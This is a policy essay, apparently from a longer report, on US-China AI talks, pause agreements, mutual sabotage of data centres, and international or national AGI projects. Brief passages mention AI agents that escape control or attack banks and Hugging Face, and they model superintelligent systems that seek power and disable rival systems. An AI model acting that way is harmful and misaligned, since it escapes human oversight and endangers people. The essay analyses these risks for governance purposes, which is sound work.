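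The same calculation can include more states. If *n* states are level, each has only a 1/*n* chance of winning when all of them pause, so the more states there are, the less each gives up by breaking the agreement.

| Number of level states | Value to each if all pause | How bad disaster must be for the pause to hold (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 |

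An agreement among five states therefore needs almost twice as much fear as one between two, but going from five to ten makes little difference. The table assumes, pessimistically, that a state that breaks the agreement always wins before the others can react. It also treats the states as equals, although a sixth country with a small AI project would give up much less by staying in the agreement.

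Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage and when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. They also think fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. President Trump's fears may also differ from the public's. In November he said that AI "may be too super", but also that "whoever wins SI wins".

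Other researchers disagree about which game describes the situation states are in. Katzke and Futerman, whom Roussel and colleagues cite, think states are already in a game of trust, because a race raises the risk of war as well as the risk of losing control of AI. Abraham and colleagues combine the two views in a model where the game depends on how much states gain from AI along the way and how soon they expect it to match people.

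### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China started with a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which are much smaller steps than a moratorium. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, held a first session on AI during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, according to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both governments had announced these steps by the end of that week, when Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington.

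ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical official wording from both governments. They would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council did not. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. Two governments can easily publish separate versions, but a declaration by eighty countries would probably have needed a compromise over the name.

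Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These are sensible places to start, because neither government gains if a criminal gets such a weapon. On 10 November he said that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, but that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

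Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention weapons (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that promise, but neither version includes a way to check compliance.

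At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or how they would apply, according to KJZZ.

Another session of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that session produced anything. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for Caixin, that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from exchanging views to setting rules.

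The incident channel could be useful sooner. If a swarm of agents like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message might stop Beijing from blaming the US government for the attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. To send an alert, a government would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Soviet officials would not admit the cause of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, although they also had a treaty violation to hide.

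A channel between two states fails if either stops answering. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and rarely used it after agreeing to restore it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. For this reason, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

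Inequality between countries may be a larger obstacle to an actual limit. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Gromyko could have made the same complaint about Baruch's plan, and China already makes this complaint about nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but Global Times described three-way arms negotiations as unfair as long as China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

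### Larger forums

Governments have also discussed AI in much larger groups. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration saying that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was too general to require much of anyone, which seems to be why so many signed.

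A smaller network of government AI institutes does technical work. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In 2025 its members jointly tested AI agents in several languages for problems such as leaking private data. At the end of that year the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". China is not a member, so the network can help its members agree on how to test a model but gives Americans little information about how Chinese officials test theirs.

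In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Under the resolution, which excludes military AI, the panel is to produce an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

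China supports both talks with the US and talks at the UN. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" in September and said that the UN should have the central role. Its support for the UN may be sincere, but it is also convenient, since China has more support in the General Assembly than it has bargaining power against a richer rival with better chips. The Trump administration prefers to deal with China alone, and Trump talks of guardrails made by "the two of us".

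The two governments can discuss matters, such as an escaped agent or the results of a secret test, that neither would raise in front of 190 others. They could also slow most of the world's frontier development without anyone else's consent. But they can't speak for the countries that would suffer from a disaster, and they can't maintain a limit on computing power without help from Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

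Wide forums can include those countries, and they can continue when the United States and China aren't talking. A panel of 40 scientists is more likely to convince Brazil or Indonesia that a danger is real than a joint statement by the two countries selling them AI is. But the panel can't make a developer wait, and the United States, which has the most advanced developers, voted against it.

The nuclear treaties combined the two approaches. A few governments wrote the text and then invited the rest to join. France and China stayed out of the test ban because they thought countries that had finished their own atmospheric tests were asking others to give theirs up. If the United States and China wrote AI rules that suited the models they already had, the next country to approach the frontier might object for the same reason.

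## Would a single leading country, or a single joint project, be safer?

The main argument for one country having a large lead is that it could slow down without falling behind. But the lead helps only if the country uses it to improve safety, and trying to gain it may provoke a rival. Some researchers would rather have several powers that can stop one another, and others want governments to build the most powerful AI together. A separate proposal would merge the developers inside one country, which wouldn't change how many countries are racing.

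To compare these proposals, suppose country A has an AI that can do most AI research by itself. Its developers think they need six months to learn how to control the next model, which will be much stronger. Country B is behind and keeps going at the same speed whatever A does. Suppose A pauses for those six months. If B starts four months behind, it will be two months ahead by the end of the pause. If B starts 18 months behind, A will still lead by a year.

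### A lead to spend on safety

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential early case for a large lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster until they far surpass people. He argued that the United States could then "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for example by moving more work to alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). It could also use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never lose power, so he thought a Chinese victory would be a disaster in its own right.

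William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, also wants a lead, but wants a group of countries to hold it. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he suggests training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the group gets decisively ahead and can go slowly at the most dangerous points. The larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly accept that in return for being able to stop and start. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Amodei's pacing proposal depends on a lead in the same way.

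But A doesn't have to use its 18 months for safety, and could instead keep racing to make its lead permanent. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue global AI dominance and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are better evidence for Aschenbrenner's view, although they lasted weeks and most followed embarrassing incidents.

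How A extends its lead from 4 months to 18 also matters. If A works faster, it may skip precautions on the way, and the later pause may only make up for what it skipped. If it instead slows B down, for instance with chip controls, it can be careful throughout, but B would then have a grievance and a reason to act before the gap grows.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem worth winning also make it very dangerous to enter. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China's leaders know it, they have a strong reason to stop the United States from winning, by force if necessary. The race would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and victory could give the winning government enough power to undermine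 its own democracy.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar case in October 2026. They warn that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it built. They also think Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lot of China, whose leaders would have to refrain from attacking while the United States reached superintelligence, and then either accept an American safety regime or give in to force with losses Americans could bear.

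Even a very long lead in AI might not let a country dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give a country only limited leverage over such a rival. The rival could move its missile launchers unpredictably, use decoys and cut its control systems off from outside networks, and nobody could realistically rehearse a strike meant to destroy its whole arsenal at once. A perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve, and an enemy could get around it by smuggling bombs in.

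Fearon's argument weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, because A can't force B to accept its rules. It also weakens the objection that the plan would lead to war, because B has less to fear from A's lead. But Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. If B's government wrongly thinks A is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it may attack anyway.

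A might not be able to keep its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears within months, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index and describe a period that ended early that year. At the end of 2026 China was still six to nine months behind, even though each American advance had usually reached Chinese models within a year. Supporters of a lead could reply that A only needs to be first when the six months of safety work matter most, even if it can't keep any one advance to itself for long.

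Theft is harder to answer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor to the volume, cites RAND's finding that frontier companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. Three months into the pause, an 18-month lead would be down to 15 months. If B then stole A's best model, it would close that gap at once, and A could no longer finish its safety work without risking B overtaking it. A leader that plans to use its lead for safety work therefore has to secure its models first, which also takes time.

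### Powers that can stop one another

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. A rival might start by secretly hacking a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, and think it roughly describes the present situation because large data centres are hard to protect.

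They think an uncontrolled race would be much worse, and compare it to "global Russian roulette" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Their reason is that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

A state doesn't need frontier AI of its own to stop someone else's project. Russia has no developer near the frontier, but it has hackers and missiles that it could use for sabotage. If the threat of sabotage works as a deterrent, more countries may be able to block a dangerous project than to build one, and the leader would have a reason for restraint even without a close rival.

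The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats differ in timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure one has happened. Under mutual sabotage, B has to act before A succeeds, using incomplete intelligence to judge which training run is the dangerous one and whether it is already too late to stop A.

In their 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see clearly enough what their rivals are doing, agree on what would justify an attack, or count on the attack succeeding. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over something that looks harmless from outside. They add that a visible intelligence explosion might change this, and that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles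 in Cuba.

Sabotage may also be least effective when A is far ahead, which is when B needs it most. Suppose each successful attack delays A by three months. If A is 4 months ahead, two attacks would put B in front. If A is 18 months ahead, B would need six to draw level, and A would probably retaliate or move its computers underground long before the sixth. B might still attack once or twice to gain time for negotiation, but the threat of sabotage would then be a way to start talks, and it would work only if A wanted them.

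Mueller's chapter considers the same problem from the perspective of a state that fears an attack. Such a state can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by being open or sharing technology. Protection undermines the balance that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, because the threat of sabotage can't restrain a state whose data centres nobody can sabotage. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and hackers can hide that. Mueller also doubts that China would want to sabotage American projects. It might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they built and put it to better use, in which case an attack would destroy something it hoped to acquire.

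Supporters of deterrence can reply that the threat doesn't have to be certain. A government considering a bid for dominance would have to bet a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars on its rivals doing nothing. The threat would also be more useful if both sides could see enough of each other's projects to avoid attacking by mistake.

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, thinks mistakes of this kind are the main danger. In her chapter, she argues that the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. A faster race could shorten that period, provided governments could see how well each other's systems performed and how much computing power went into training them. Once AGI existed, it might help leaders forecast how a crisis would unfold.

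Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion in the next chapter. He thinks speed makes companies careless. He notes that in 2023 developers sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new model. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so she worried about decades of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, the uncertain period is already short, and racing could shorten it by only a few months. Kreps also assumed a degree of openness that competition may erode. Without that openness, a faster race would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to check.

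Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose narrower cooperation between rivals. Civilian and military AI are so alike that treaty inspectors would have to examine both a country's economy and its armed forces. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military systems recognisable, using tools such as watermarks or special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to rich markets. This might make B less likely to mistake a commercial project for a weapon, but it wouldn't give A its six months.

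### One international project

MacAskill has proposed one of the most detailed plans for developing AGI jointly. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip industry. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop the AGI.

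Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

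With nine founders, any four could block a release. They couldn't vote to stop a training run, because that isn't on MacAskill's list of major decisions and the United States has a majority. To stop one, they would have to use the kill switches, which he would give to the leaders of every founding country. He would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that the United States couldn't take the finished AI for itself.

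Companies could buy some of the shares on sale, but only countries could vote, which could weaken these checks. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two-thirds. The other founders' right to block major decisions would then depend entirely on the separate count of founders. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of his details to be wrong, so this flaw is probably easy to correct.

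He argues against a purely American project because partner countries could prevent a dictatorship, and their money, chips and staff might lengthen the lead. A joint project would also be more likely than regulated private companies to end the race, and it might protect its models better because governments would be more involved.

Much of this depends on China. MacAskill doesn't include it among the founders because he assumes that the United States would refuse, but he would invite it to join, and he leaves out Taiwan to make that easier. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, some shares and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that continued would lose all AI-related trade. If China refused to join, the project would unite one country that has several frontier developers with eight that have few or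 none, and it would still be in a race with China. It might be safer than an American project for other reasons.

MacAskill himself lists several drawbacks of a joint project. More governments mean more bureaucracy, which could let a competitor catch up or lead to a fatal mistake. In the example, if A's partners spent two months debating the six-month pause while training continued, the dangerous model might be finished before the vote. If training stopped during the debate, A would use up half of a four-month lead before the safety work began. To reduce these risks, MacAskill proposes giving the partners a say on only a few questions and leaving daily decisions to the United States. That would make the project quicker but give the United States more control over it.

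More governments also mean more people who could leak secrets. Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members. A comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AGI project could share only some of its information and require members and contractors to meet strict security rules. It also points out that members would have less reason to build their own frontier models, which they might otherwise publish. A joint project could therefore leak more secrets and still slow the spread of AI overall.

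The most serious worry is that the first project to build AGI could gain too much power. A note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, that project could become a world government in practice, whatever its founders intended. The series recommends temporary arrangements for this reason, and MacAskill's draft treaty would have members replace their arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a project with that much power might be able to ignore the deadline.

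Rendall and colleagues think an international monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so the project could delay others but not keep its monopoly forever. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, because no government wants a rival to lose control of its AI and a country that solved alignment would have good reason to share the solution.

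Less drastic plans would leave the developers separate. Another Forethought note proposes that the United States pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses an agreed threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Even A, with its 4-month lead, could pause that long and stay ahead, though a month is very little time to draft a treaty. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. He expects life during the slowdown to still feel "faster than any period in human history".

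### One project inside one country

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A programme that replaced OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI with a single project would not change the number of competing countries, because all five companies are American.

Centralising AI development in a single project could let a country use more of its lead. Suppose country A is 18 months ahead of country B, but A's three leading companies are spaced two months apart. The first company can pause for only two months before the second catches up. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it could pause for the whole 18 months. This may be the best argument for centralising, because it explains why a country with a comfortable lead can behave as if it had none.

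In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively opposed merging Western projects into one, mostly because of the effect on power. Several companies can expose one another's abuses and offer customers and staff an alternative, while a single project could leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology in the country. The effects on racing and security seemed less clear to them. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. The government could protect one project very well, but that project would also be a more attractive target for spies.

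*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development, and a separate team would manage that risk. A geopolitics division would prepare for stolen model weights, threats of military action and attempts by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping future agreements.

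These are sensible precautions, but the project's leaders could overrule all of them unless someone outside the project had the power to object. The leaders might also carry on after the reason for hurrying had gone, as the Manhattan Project did after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb.

A government can get much of the benefit without a merger. If A passed a law that made all three companies pause at once, A could use its lead just as a single project would. The government could also help several companies with security. The case for a merger then depends on the claim that one site is much easier to guard than several, or that companies would find ways around the law. Both are possible, but neither seems strong enough to justify concentrating so much power.

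### How many countries, and how many superintelligences?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. The number of such systems can differ from the number of countries building them, though the two are easily confused. One country might run many powerful systems with different goals, and if two countries each built one, the first system might disable the second.

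In their model, the first system to appear attacks any other as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The second starts later, by the length of its lag. The first ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose a defence takes 3 months to prepare. If B's system lags A's by 4 months, A's system must be able to attack within 7 months to be the only survivor. If the lag is 18 months, it has 21 months. An attack that takes a year to prepare would therefore leave both systems surviving with the shorter lag, but only A's with the longer one. If an attack takes a few days, only A's system survives in either case. In one of their examples, the lag is several months, attack and defence each take days, and the chance of a single survivor is at least 92%.

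The model describes AI systems that seek power for themselves, so it can't show what a government would do with the same lead. It does show a drawback that Aschenbrenner's argument leaves out. A long lead gives A more time to make its AI safe, but if that work fails, the lead also makes it less likely that any other system can resist A's AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one. If each new system had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single survivor would be friendly only one time in ten, but a large population would probably include some friendly systems, about a tenth of the total. Even if most were hostile, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main danger is a long war between the systems, in which people could die as bystanders.

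The example depends on the systems being independent. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65%. If developers built all ten by the same method and with the same flaw, that chance could stay near 10%. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but they all came from one company, and their number provided no check on what they did. Several countries working separately might produce systems that differ more than copies of one model do, unless the countries had copied one another's methods. One friendly system among ten might also be too weak to help.

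One country could build several superintelligences in different ways and have them monitor one another, without racing other countries. A preference for several superintelligences therefore isn't an argument for more countries at the frontier. It's unclear, however, whether anyone knows how to make these systems reliably independent.

### Four months ahead or eighteen

The table sets out what supporters of each proposal would want A to do, and what would count against them.

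| Proposal | A is 4 months ahead | A is 18 months ahead | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a large lead | Widen the lead before pausing for long | Take the six months, then negotiate from strength | A leader with plenty of time spends it on making AI more capable |
| Deter by sabotage | Hold back, because B could stop a bid for dominance | Accept limits before B attacks | B does nothing, its attacks barely delay A, or they start a war |
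| Join an international project | Pool chips and staff to gain time | Share control of major decisions, then pause | Members train models secretly, or outsiders speed up |
| Merge the developers in A | End the race at home so that A can use all 4 months | Pause without fear of a competitor at home | The merged project is no more careful than the companies were, or a law slows them just as well |

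The United States is between the two cases. With a lead of six to nine months, it would be level with China or up to three months ahead after a six-month pause, if China kept up its speed. If China also slowed down, as ChinaTalk's analysis suggests, the United States would keep more of its lead. A theft of American models during the pause would shrink the lead. For a lead of this size, how well American companies guard their models may matter as much as how many months ahead they are.
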